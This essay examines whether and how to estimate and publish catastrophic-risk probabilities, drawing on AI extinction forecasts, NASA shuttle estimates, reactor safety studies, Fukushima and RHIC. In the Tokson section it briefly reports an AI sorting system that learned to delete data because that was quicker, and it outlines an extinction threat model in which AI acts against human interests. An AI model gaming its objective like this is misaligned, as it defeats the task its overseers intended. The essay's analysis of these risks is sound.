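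They also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule may add to this, because a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. A forecaster with a wide range in mind therefore has a reason to report its upper end.

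Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a precise figure makes the problem worse because it gives a guess more authority than it deserves. Most of the probabilities people meet come from a method that works, so people trust a number more than the same opinion in words. When an expert expresses a vague fear as "10 percent", a policymaker is left with the same vague fear, but it now seems to be based on a measurement. Their example is Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15 percent. They would want a figure about a thousand times lower before calling anyone an optimist. But the example also counts in favour of numbers, since experts could see how strange Khan's optimism was only because she gave a figure.

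### Deciding without a probability

Matthew Tokson's *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), published by Lawfare, is a direct reply. Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, points out that governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities. He adds that a large part of existing law would be invalid if governments could not restrict freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people reject. When a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, he recommends a "maximin" strategy, choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He thinks this favours regulating AI now over waiting until the costs and benefits can be measured.

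Maximin ignores probabilities, so on its own it would have governments guard against every imaginable disaster. Tokson avoids this by limiting it to nontrivial risks, but deciding which risks are nontrivial takes at least a rough estimate. He cites a survey in which most AI experts gave extinction or something equivalent a probability of 10 percent or more. He also suggests breaking extinction into steps and multiplying their probabilities. The steps are that someone develops AI more capable than people, the AI acts against human interests, and humanity dies out as other displaced species have. Each step has some precedent. Machines already beat people at chess and Go, and one AI system trained to quickly sort data learned to delete it instead because that was quicker. Since humans came to dominate the Earth's ecosystems, other species have died out 100 to 1,000 times faster than before.

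I think these precedents show that each step is possible, but not how likely it is. Multiplying the steps' estimated probabilities also compounds the errors. If each of three estimates could be three times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would be worth having even if the risk were negligible, so their opponent Tokson is not quite right to present them as wanting policymakers to ignore catastrophic risks from AI. They reject restricting AI development, saying that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. A commenter on their essay asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Someone can know that a policy makes an outcome more likely without knowing how likely the outcome is, but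 Narayanan and Kapoor would need to argue separately that restrictions have this effect, and they left that argument to a later essay.

The remaining disagreement is about expensive measures that are worthwhile only if the risk is substantial. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people, while Tokson thinks expert warnings of catastrophe are enough to justify precautions. Whoever is right, the uncertainty helps a developer less than it might seem, because an estimate of one in a million would be as unsupported as an estimate of 10 percent.

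Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, argues that decision-makers only sometimes need the probability. Suppose a $1 million precaution would prevent a $10 billion accident. The precaution is worth buying if the accident's probability is above 1 in 10,000. Analysts who cannot agree whether the probability is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 don't need to settle the question, because the precaution is worth buying either way. They would need a better estimate only if their range extended below 1 in 10,000.

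*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, by SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox, surveys ten methods. In a response, the risk analyst Seth Baum found that the easier a method is to use, the worse its results tend to be. A good estimate therefore takes a lot of work, so it makes sense to ask first whether anyone needs it. Baum added that decision-makers often care less about the number than about what they can learn from the analysis behind it. In their reply, *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted this trade-off between rigour and ease of use, but thought researchers in the field could easily improve both.

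### NASA's estimates and NASA's losses

Spaceflight offers a test of these arguments, because people estimated the risks of NASA's crewed programmes before the flights took place. The General Electric study that NASA abandoned during Apollo put the chance of a Moon landing and safe return below 5 percent. NASA then attempted seven landings, completed six and brought all seven crews home. If each attempt had a 5 percent chance of success, the odds against six or more successes in seven would have been about 10 million to one.

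Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) explain that some of the Apollo figures were so pessimistic because analysts built them from conservative estimates for each subsystem. Suppose a spacecraft has 100 subsystems that must all work, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The mission then has about a 90 percent chance of success. If a cautious analyst assumes a 3 percent chance of failure for each subsystem, which does not look absurd on its own, the estimated chance of success falls to about 5 percent. General Electric may also have assessed a less safe design than the one that flew, since NASA worked hard on safety after a fire killed three astronauts on the launch pad in 1967. This is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

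Willoughby, Apollo's reliability chief, recalled that when the study ended, "we threw all that garbage out and got down to work". NASA relied instead on failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and rank them by how bad the result would be. According to IEEE Spectrum, a failure that threatened the crew or the vehicle was "Criticality 1", and one that threatened only the mission was "Criticality 2". The ranking shows which failures would matter most, but not which are likely.

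When the Shuttle first flew in 1981, NASA assured the public that it was as safe as a Boeing 747, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. By then the agency had been forced to produce some numbers, because it planned to launch Galileo, a Jupiter probe with a plutonium power source, and government rules required a safety review of any launch carrying nuclear material.

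The J. H. Wiggins Company carried out the first study between 1979 and 1982. Its author noted that other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically once in every 34 to 59 launches. The committee overseeing the contract decided this record was out of date, because some of the motors were 10 to 20 years old, and told the company to assume a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for each of the Shuttle's two boosters. It also asked for a second calculation using 1 in 10,000. Teledyne Energy Systems reviewed this work for the Air Force in 1983. It complained that the figures had "no quantitative justification at all", reanalysed the launch data, and got a failure rate of around 1 in 100.

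A 1985 NASA analysis put the probability of a fracture in the booster casing or its joints at 1 in 100,000. Before *Challenger*, officials regularly quoted the same odds for a disaster on any flight, according to The New York Times (2005). Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, told Congress that the figure came from engineering judgment in reviewing the design, because the agency did not think it had a statistical database to use.

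In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report on *Challenger*, Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that, at management's figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one. The range safety official had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA objected that the rockets in that count were unmanned.

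Feynman agreed with NASA that verifying a risk of 1 in 100,000 would take too many tests, since any feasible series would produce only successes. But this was a reason not to measure the risk only if it was already known to be tiny. If the risk was much higher, a reasonable number of flights would reveal failures and near failures, and ordinary statistics could give a fair estimate.

On Shuttle flights before the *Challenger* accident, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. On one flight the erosion went a third of the way to the depth at which a ring would fail, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not designed to erode, so any erosion showed that the engineers did not understand what was happening. In January 1986 a booster joint failed and destroyed *Challenger* on the Shuttle's 25th flight. *Columbia*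 broke up on its return from orbit in 2003.

| Estimate | How it was made | Chance of losing a Shuttle on one flight |
|---|---|---|
| Wiggins, 1979–82 | Rocket records, replaced by the committee's assumptions | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Teledyne, 1983 | Rocket records | Around 1 in 100 (boosters only) |
| NASA management, before *Challenger* | Engineering judgment | 1 in 100,000 |
| Study for NASA's risk programme, 1988 | Risk assessment after *Challenger* | 1 in 78 (launch to payload release) |
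| Actual record, 1981–2011 | Two losses in 135 flights | 1 in 68 |

Two shuttle losses in 135 flights are too few to estimate the loss rate precisely, but they are enough to rule out NASA management's figure of 1 in 100,000. If that had been the risk on every flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. At a risk of 1 in 100, it would have been 39 percent.

### What numbers built from components leave out

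The early flights were much more dangerous than the average suggests. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin 2011) applied NASA's latest risk model, which included lessons from both accidents, to the Shuttle as it had been at earlier dates. For the first flight, the model gives a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew and vehicle. Among the many scenarios in that total is a 1 in 600 chance that a software error destroys the vehicle during ascent and the ejection seats fail to save the crew (Orr 2015). The estimated risk rises to about 1 in 10 soon after the first flight and falls little before *Challenger*. If that is right, NASA had only about an 8 percent chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss, as it did. Either NASA was lucky or the retrospective estimate is somewhat too high.

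NASA could not have calculated this figure in 1981, even if it had believed in the method. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) removed what the accidents had revealed from the same model, to see what a careful analyst could have worked out beforehand. Just before *Challenger*, the true risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have given. Such an assessment combines component failures through the connections that engineers designed, but both accidents happened through connections that nobody had designed. On *Challenger*, hot gas from a booster joint burned into the adjacent fuel tank, and on *Columbia*, foam from the tank made a hole in the wing. Testing the parts separately would not have revealed either problem, and testing whole vehicles often enough would have cost too much.

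Numbers built from component data can therefore be wrong in either direction. Cautious assumptions about each part made the Apollo figures much too high, and missing interactions would have made a Shuttle figure too low. Even so, a Shuttle estimate five times too low would have been far more useful than management's 1 in 100,000, and it would have helped NASA find some of the danger. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, describes NASA's later model as a way to find the largest sources of risk and help managers decide how to reduce them. Baum takes a similar view of what risk analysis is for.

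The case also weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments. They treat the wide spread of AI forecasts as a sign that the forecasts are worthless, but estimates for the Shuttle's main engines were just as scattered, even though there was evidence that could narrow the disagreement. The manufacturer's engineers said 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at Marshall said 1 in 300, management said 1 in 100,000, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman got a rough figure from the test log. The engines had run for 250,000 seconds, or about 500 missions' worth, with 16 serious failures, only three of them in the second half. He guessed that the next 500 missions' worth would bring at least one new surprise, which gives 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

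Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for extinction from AI, because there is no record of other superintelligent AIs from which to estimate the risk. The best early estimates of the Shuttle's risk came from the record of other rockets, which the committee was wrong to dismiss. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that engineers add a margin for risks they have not thought of, but the size of their margin comes from past accidents. The true initial risk was about three times the known risk for the Atlas rocket and about ten times for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, and reactor accidents give factors in a similar range. An AI developer could add up the risks of the failures it expects, but it would have no comparable history from which to choose a margin. NASA also learned most from its disasters, and Hamlin found that the risk fell substantially only after them, but nobody can learn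 from extinction in this way.

Feynman's point about the O-rings does carry over to AI. When an AI system behaves in a way its designers did not intend, that is evidence that they do not fully understand it, whether or not anyone can turn that evidence into a probability.

### Too uncertain to act on, or too uncertain to disclose

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about whether policymakers should act on a forecast. They say explicitly that they are not asking forecasters to stop publishing, and that forecasts may be useful to companies making their own decisions. They want each forecast to come with a clear account of its evidence and method, so that policymakers can judge whether it is good enough to use. Their argument does not support a company withholding an estimate it has already made of the chance of a catastrophe.

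A reader can learn from an estimate without relying on it. Someone who hears that a company's analysts disagree about whether a risk is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000 should not treat either figure as established, but has learned that some of the people who know most about the project think the risk could be 1 in 10. People often confuse the claim that a number is unreliable with the claim that it should not be released, perhaps because the first sounds like a reason for the second.

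The Wiggins study shows that an unreliable number can be useful if its basis is given with it. The study set out the failure record of earlier rockets and reported the committee's decision to replace that record. The final figures were poor, but the Teledyne study could identify why and used the launch data to produce a better estimate. The figure of 1 in 100,000 gave a reviewer much less to work with because it came from engineers' judgment of the design.

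An organisation that withholds a number because it is too uncertain also has to argue that readers would misunderstand it, and that the misunderstanding would do more harm than having no number. The NASA Administrator's fear about the General Electric figures was different, because they could have damaged the Moon programme even if they had been accurate.

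## No publication because disclosure would do harm

An organisation that withholds a safety document can argue that publishing it might frighten people needlessly, help an attacker, supply evidence for a lawsuit, give away trade secrets, or make the organisation look worse than rivals that publish nothing. It can also argue that analysts may stop writing what they think if they expect outsiders to read their work.

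A safety document contains a method, supporting detail and a conclusion, and each harm from disclosure comes mainly from one or two of these parts. An organisation that withholds the whole document therefore has to explain why it could not black out the harmful part or show the full text to a regulator in confidence.

### Deaths without a believable probability

In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States. Congress was preparing the Price-Anderson Act, a law on who would pay for a reactor accident, and wanted to know how bad an accident could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated this in the AEC's 1957 report *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740. WASH-740 assumed a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, 30 miles upwind of a major city,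 according to Nuclear Monitor (2007). If the cooling, emergency cooling and containment all failed, up to 3,400 people would die and 43,000 would be injured, and property damage would come to $7 billion.

The study contained much less about probability. In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, NRC historian Wellock (2021) recounts that the AEC polled experts and called the probability "exceedingly low", about one in a million per reactor per year. The AEC also admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

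The AEC published the 1957 study, which became popular with opponents of nuclear power. Dixy Lee Ray, a later AEC chairman, called it an "albatross around our necks". In 1964 the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC asked for an update. Reactors were larger than in 1957 and held more radioactive material, so the new estimates were worse. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives them as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage.

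The AEC then looked for a probability to accompany the estimated deaths. A contractor, Planning Research Corporation, used the short operating record of existing reactors to conclude that a reactor would have a major accident at most once in 500 years. This limit may have been so high only because reactors had not run for long, but at that rate a future fleet of 1,000 reactors would have two major accidents a year. Another estimate, based on judgment, failure data and system diagrams, put the probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion per year. Wellock writes that even at the pessimistic end of that range, a reactor running since the time of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. The AEC's regulatory staff decided the estimates were useless.

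The AEC did not publish the update, and Wellock attributes this to the failure of the probability estimates. The update's existence was publicly known, and both opponents of nuclear power and Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked for it. The AEC refused them, but promised Gravel an entirely new study. In 1973 Myron Cherry, a lawyer for antinuclear groups, threatened to sue, and the AEC's leaders concluded that they had to release the update.

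The AEC had some reason to worry about disclosure. A figure of 45,000 deaths is not a catastrophe estimate, because it measures how bad an accident could be but not how likely one is, and a frightened reader could easily take it for a forecast. But the AEC also withheld what it had learned about probability. In 1957 it had told the public that nobody knew the exact probability. By 1965 it knew that two methods of estimating it disagreed by a factor of at least 200,000.

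The worry that a study will cause alarm is a reason to withhold its conclusion. Redacting the death toll would have addressed the AEC's worry, but readers would not have learned the consequences that the study estimated. Giving a regulator confidential access would have added little, because the AEC was the regulator.

### How the worst cases reached the newspapers

In 1982 the public heard mostly about how many people a reactor accident could kill, although the estimates had probabilities attached. The NRC had hired Sandia National Laboratories to help it decide how far from cities to allow new reactors. For 91 American sites, Sandia calculated the consequences of an accident in different weather, assuming that each site had the same reactor and that it had released a very large amount of radioactivity. On 1 November *The Washington Post* printed the highest figures for individual plants.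 Science News' *Markey Elects to Release Reactor Risks* (1982) reported that Congressman Edward Markey had chosen to make them public.

The model's results for Allens Creek, a site in Texas, show how much a newspaper's choice of figure can change how the risk looks. They appear on a page of computer output in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Description of Risk and Risk Extremes in Sandia Siting Study* (1982), a briefing that agency staff gave nine days after the story. If the large release happened there, the model gave an 89 percent chance of no early deaths from radiation. The average number of early deaths was 31. The peak was about 7,400, which required the worst combination of wind and rain and had about a 1 in 40,000 chance of following such a release. The NRC assumed that a given plant would have a release of this size once in 100,000 years, so the peak accident would happen about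 once in 4 billion years.

The staff estimated the chance of the worst case at a typical plant as one in a billion per year. They conceded that the exact value was "quite uncertain" but thought nobody could reasonably dispute that it was very low. The estimate relies on their figure of one in 100,000 for a large release, so any doubt about that figure applies equally to the one in a billion.

Sandia National Laboratories left the peak figures out of its own report. Its *Comments on Washington Post / Wire Service Reports* (1982), a letter to the NRC's chairman, explains that the analysts thought the peaks had "no practical significance". The *Post* took them from raw output that Sandia had given the NRC on microfiche. The newspaper also reported that an accident at the Indian Point 3 reactor, near New York City, could cost about $300 billion. Sandia said that number came from a different draft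 and made sense only when multiplied by the accident's yearly probability, which gave an expected cost of about $3 million over the plant's remaining life.

Critics accused the NRC of hiding the worst case. The staff replied that the agency and the industry had been publishing such figures for years, and listed a 1978 Sandia report, a 1980 task force report on Indian Point, a 1981 study of the Zion plant and twenty environmental statements, two of which were still being printed. In 1980 the NRC's chairman had sent the Senate a range of 700 to 50,000 early deaths for a one-in-a-billion accident. The list is a good answer to the charge of concealment. It also weakens the argument that disclosure would cause alarm, since similar numbers had been published with their probabilities and caused far less of a stir, though perhaps only because few people read environmental statements.

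It is less clear whether Sandia withheld anything than it is for the 1965 update. A letter in the NRC's files shows that the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, asked for the drafts in June 1982, but the report was still under review and came out in November. Leaving out the peaks was a defensible technical choice, but it worked out badly. Because Sandia's report had no table of peaks with their probabilities, other people made their own tables. *Impact of a Meltdown at Nuclear Plant*, a copy from the campaign group NIRS, lists peak deaths, injuries and damage for each plant but no probabilities. The Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility adds its own figures, which are three to four times higher.

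### Tokyo, March 2011

Officials have a better reason to fear alarm during an emergency. If tens of millions of people try to leave a city at once, they may block the roads for those in real danger, and people will get hurt even if the disaster never comes. This was the Japanese government's position two weeks after the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, when reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant had melted down. Shunsuke Kondo, chairman of the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, had prepared a worst-case scenario at the request of Prime Minister Naoto Kan. It included an explosion at reactor 1, which officials thought unlikely by then, and the melting of 1,535 fuel assemblies in a storage pool. People up to 250 kilometres away, including the residents of Tokyo, might have wanted to leave.

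A small group of senior officials saw the 15-page document in late March. Common Dreams' *Japanese Govt Kept Secret Worst Case Scenario Post Fukushima* (2012) quotes a government source who told the Kyodo news agency that they discussed keeping its existence secret. They kept it secret by treating it as Kondo's personal paper until the end of December, according to The Japan Times' *Cabinet kept alarming nuke report secret* (2012). Kan and others publicly insisted there was no need for such measures, VOA (2012) reported. An independent inquiry later found that the government had feared a "devil's chain reaction" while assuring the public all was under control, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Officials feared evacuation of Tokyo after 2011 tsunami*.

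Goshi Hosono, Kan's special adviser on the crisis, defended withholding the scenario in January 2012. He said that the government had not wanted to cause excessive worry, and that residents would have had enough time to evacuate if the worst had come. The second point weakens the first, because if so, the government could have told residents this when it published the scenario, which would have given them a reason to stay where they were. Researchers have studied whether people would panic anyway.

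Fear of causing alarm may also justify silence for some days or weeks, but it does not explain nine months of it, and it never justified denying that the document existed. Sharing the scenario with more officials would have allowed them to prepare and met much of the government's worry. CBS News' *Japan gov't hid worst-case nuclear scenario* notes that the document raised doubts about whether the government could have managed an evacuation of that size. The scenario was again mainly an account of consequences, and nobody had estimated a probability of losing Tokyo that the public could have weighed.

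### Help to attackers

People can use a description of how a system fails to make it fail. This risk is clearest when methods and details are published, but during a war even revealing that someone is asking the question can do harm. When physicists on the American atomic bomb project wondered whether an explosion might set fire to the air, they could not have consulted the public without revealing the bomb to Germany.

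The worry was that a bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse and release energy, heating the air around them until the reaction spread through the whole atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the calculation in 1946, a year after Trinity, the first nuclear test. They compared the energy released by the reactions with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation, and found that the losses were always larger. Their summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, gives no probabilities. It concludes that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started". It adds that a bomb would have to be far larger than any then under consideration to reach the necessary temperature, and that a further loss of energy from electrons to light would make a chain reaction in air impossible.

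"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" analysed nuclear fusion before anyone had built a hydrogen bomb, so the government had an obvious reason to keep its method secret. Once the world knew about atomic bombs, the conclusion revealed nothing sensitive. Time reported that Hans Bethe told a Senate committee that igniting the atmosphere or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely". Redaction is meant to withhold sensitive details while releasing the conclusion, and AI developers rely on the same idea when they black out parts of their risk reports. Without the method, however, the senators had to take Bethe's word for it.

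Because the calculation was not public, the number that people remembered came from a magazine. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported a conversation with Arthur Compton in *The American Weekly*, and in 1975 the physicist H. C. Dudley revived it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Horgan writes in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that Compton approved the test after calculating odds of catastrophe "slightly less" than one in three million. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* cites Buck's article for a limit of three in one million, above which Compton would not go ahead. The two figures differ by a factor of nine, and the first is an estimate while the second is a threshold. Kent found no calculation behind the figure, and Bethe told Horgan that he had never considered it a real possibility that the test would ignite the air. So there is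 no evidence that the project made an estimate and hid it.

At nuclear power stations, the dangerous details are which equipment to destroy and how long the operators would then have to respond. Duke Energy's timeline for a flood at Oconee is such a detail, so the NRC could reasonably have removed it. A yearly chance of accidental dam failure is much less useful to an attacker, who would cause the failure deliberately. A list of deaths by plant might help someone choose a target, but outsiders can produce such figures themselves. Riverkeeper (2009), an environmental group, published an estimate that an attack on Indian Point could cause up to 44,000 early deaths, or up to 518,000 later deaths from cancer, and used it to demand better security. In most cases, publishing a redacted version addresses the concern about attackers, and a regulator with security clearance can read the rest.

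### Lawsuits and trade secrets

If a company writes down a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster and goes ahead, anyone who later sues it can use the estimate, and any record of who knew about it, as evidence that the accident was foreseeable. The company's lawyers may therefore advise it to publish nothing, or to make no estimate at all. Redaction offers limited protection, because a court may order the company to produce the original. Confidential filing with a regulator helps only if the law keeps the filing out of court.

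In the reactor case, liability mostly led to disclosure. Congress requested WASH-740 because it could not design an indemnity law without some idea of the damage. The NRC sent the Senate its 1980 range as a possible basis for changing the industry's liability limits. At the one-in-a-billion level, the range was $8 billion to $100 billion. The threat of a lawsuit also forced the release of the 1965 update. Liability is the weakest of the six arguments as a public justification, since the organisation avoids a cost by leaving injured people without evidence. The argument is stronger if fear of lawsuits stops companies from analysing risks at all.

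Trade secrets are a better reason for withholding, but a narrower one. A convincing safety argument has to describe the design, and a competitor could copy an expensive idea from it. This justifies withholding methods and details, but hardly ever the conclusion, because a probability such as 1 in 10,000 doesn't reveal how a reactor is built. Sandia's siting study suggests a way around this. Its analysts assumed a standard reactor at every site, so they needed no company's design secrets, but the results described no actual plant.

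Redacting the public version of an analysis and giving a regulator access to the full version both protect trade secrets, but redaction makes it harder for the public to detect a bad number. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, engineers argued about how often a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance, such as a loss of feedwater. General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in three countries put them between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Wellock recounts that Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". A member of the public who saw only General Electric's conclusion could not have detected the problem Hanauer described.

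### Candour among silent rivals

Suppose five companies run similar plants, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, and only one publishes the figure. Customers, investors and politicians may conclude that its plant is more dangerous than the others. If they favor its rivals as a result, the risk stays the same or grows, and every company learns not to publish. A manager could sincerely want the public to know the number and still refuse to be the first to publish.

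The nuclear industry felt it was in this position. Other industries also killed people, but none had a government report like WASH-740 for its opponents to quote. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed that experts calculate and compare the risks and benefits of all technologies. By his own figures, nuclear power was safer than almost anything else. The AEC put such a comparison into the summary of *The Reactor Safety Study*, the new assessment that followed its promise to Gravel. Critics attacked the comparison for setting well-measured risks such as plane crashes beside very uncertain estimates for reactors. Comparing risks protects an organisation that publishes its estimates only if everyone calculates theirs in a similar way.

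Here the harm comes entirely from the conclusion. Redacting it would avoid the penalty but also remove the information readers most want. A regulator could collect every company's numbers confidentially and publish the total, or require all companies to publish in the same form on the same day. The penalty therefore explains why a company will not publish alone, but it is not a reason to oppose a rule that applies to every company.

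### What analysts write when they expect readers

An analyst who thinks a draft may end up in a newspaper may choose the safer number or leave out a doubt. Managers who expect publication may stop the work before it begins. James Ramey, an AEC commissioner who remembered the trouble over WASH-740, did not want the new study to look at consequences until its analysts had produced convincing probabilities. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," he said at a meeting in January 1973. Historians know of the remark from a notebook kept by Tom Murley, an AEC official, who might have written it differently for publication.

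American law lets agencies withhold advice that officials exchange before a decision, since disclosing it could do harm. In December 1982 the NRC used this privilege to refuse the Union of Concerned Scientists eleven documents, most of them draft testimony about the risks at Indian Point. It said that it could not separate the facts from the opinions. The same reply listed memos on possible sabotage at the Salem plant among the documents it was making available, so the agency guarded its analysts' drafts more closely than some security-related papers.

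The argument that disclosure would make analysts less candid covers drafts, advice and disagreements, but not a finished conclusion, and it is much weaker once the decision is made. If staff record facts and advice separately, an organisation can address it by publishing the final analysis and its data while keeping the drafts private. Giving a regulator access helps less, because analysts may be guarded with a regulator too. Withheld drafts do not always contain bad news. *NRC report downsizes estimates of deaths from nuclear plant meltdown* (Yirka, 2011) reports that in 2011 the Union of Concerned Scientists obtained an unfinished NRC study that had been in progress for six years, and that its estimates of deaths from a meltdown were lower than the earlier ones.

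*The Reactor Safety Study* is some evidence that analysts can be frank in work they expect to publish. In May 1973 Norman Rasmussen, the MIT professor who led it, gave the commissioners a rough estimate of one in a million for a core-melt accident with serious health consequences. Ramey dropped his objections, and the AEC told Congress and the press to expect good news. Rasmussen and his deputy, Saul Levine, then did the detailed work, and their public draft of August 1974 confirmed that the consequences would be low but put the overall probability of an accident at 1 in 17,000, far higher than their sponsors had expected.

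## The case for publishing the number, the evidence or both

An estimate such as *The Reactor Safety Study*'s 1 in 17,000 helps the public only if people can judge whether it is small enough. Kent tried to make that judgment for RHIC by working out how many deaths the physicists' published bounds allowed and comparing the result with the risks that regulators permit in other fields. He concluded that the bounds were far too high to settle the matter on their own.

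### How small is small enough

Dar and colleagues' bound of 2 in 100 million allowed for up to 120 expected deaths, because everyone on Earth, then about 6 billion people, faced the risk at once. For one person, a risk of that size is nothing to worry about. Kent notes that it is about a typical American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year.

Kent's defence of expected deaths also relies on risk aversion, which is why people buy insurance even though the insurer expects to profit. He also assumes that losing many lives is at least proportionately worse than losing one. Together, these premises imply that a 2 in 100 million chance of killing 6 billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. Kent guesses that most people would accept fewer than ten or so certain deaths for the sake of RHIC, and he thinks it is clear that a machine sure to kill 120 would never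 have won political approval.

Kent then compared the bounds with an official standard from the UK's National Radiological Protection Board. It required disposal sites for solid nuclear waste to keep the yearly risk of serious harm to the most exposed people below 1 in 100,000, and to go on reducing it until it fell below 1 in a million. Accidents at these sites would typically kill fewer than ten people, so he treated the policy as a limit of 1 in a million on the yearly risk of killing about five people. The world's population was about a billion times larger than that, so a consistent policy would limit the yearly risk of killing everyone to about 10⁻¹⁵, or one in a million billion.

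| Published bound over ten years | Expected deaths if the risk were that high | Yearly risk compared with 10⁻¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 billion (Jaffe and colleagues, strictest) | 0.12 | 2,000 times higher |
| 2 in 100 million (Dar and colleagues) | 120 | 2 million times higher |
| 2 in 1 million (Jaffe and colleagues, middle) | 12,000 | 200 million times higher |
| 1 in 100,000 (Jaffe and colleagues, weakest) | 60,000 | 1 billion times higher |

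The step from five people to six billion is open to question. The British limits protect individuals in the most exposed group, and a person is no more likely to die because everyone else would die too. Dar's bound is 500 times below the limit of 1 in a million a year for each person's risk, and the weakest bound equals that limit. Kent's stricter reading also depends on his premise about losing many lives at once, which most people would probably accept but which is not in the British rules.

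Counting future people makes the limit much stricter. Suppose ten billion people are alive at any one time for the next billion years, and each lives a hundred years. That comes to 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times as many as a catastrophe today would end directly, so the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year. Kent admits this calculation is crude and controversial. But the same British guidelines say that people living at any time in the future should have at least as much protection as people alive now.

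### What the arithmetic does not show

This arithmetic starts from upper bounds on the risk rather than estimates of it, so the figures of 120 and 60,000 deaths are not forecasts of what anyone expected RHIC to do. A harmless experiment can have a high upper bound if nothing like it has happened in nature, so a government that demanded a bound of 10⁻¹⁵ from observation alone would have to forbid many harmless things.

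Kent accepts that a bound is not an estimate. He was disputing the physicists' claim that the bound was reassuring enough by itself. Anyone who claims this has set the theory aside and must be willing to accept the worst case the bound allows. Kent's calculation is a good argument against that claim, but it gives no reason to think RHIC was dangerous. It also can't show that Brookhaven should have kept the machine switched off, because that depends partly on theoretical arguments Kent did not assess. Johnson goes further and thinks a bound can be a reasonable stand-in for the probability when people decide whether to go ahead, particularly if the benefit is purely intellectual.

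Critics also told Kent that he had weighed the risk of the experiment but ignored its benefits. He accepts this in part. Basic physics might one day lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and even a small chance of that could outweigh a risk of 10⁻¹⁵. But someone who argues this way is saying that the risk is worth taking, whereas the public had heard only that it was negligible.

People at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than about one in a billion a year. The test is based on the natural risk from an asteroid 10 kilometres across, which hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might well wipe out humanity. Dar's bound of 2 in a billion a year narrowly fails the test, but Kent rejects the test itself. He points out that almost everyone alive will die of natural causes within 120 years, yet an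 industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by saying that it had hardly changed the total.

### Consent and conflicts of interest

Those 10,000 people had not chosen the risk, and neither had the people whom RHIC might have endangered. An astronaut can ask about the odds and refuse to fly, but nobody can opt out of an experiment that puts the whole planet at risk. People can only object beforehand, and only if they know about the risk. Publishing a number doesn't obtain their consent, but it lets them argue about the risk in politics and in court. They may not do so, however. Kent found no sign of controversy after *The American Weekly* printed Compton's figure of three in a million in 1959.

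*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* describes a "curious absence of legal constraints" on US agencies that carry out dangerous research. Regulators often use a one in a million chance of a single death as a threshold for other activities, but the law lets an agency decide whether its own experiment is safe enough, even if the experiment might kill millions. This creates a moral hazard, because the agency gains if the experiment succeeds and the public bears most of the harm if it goes badly wrong.

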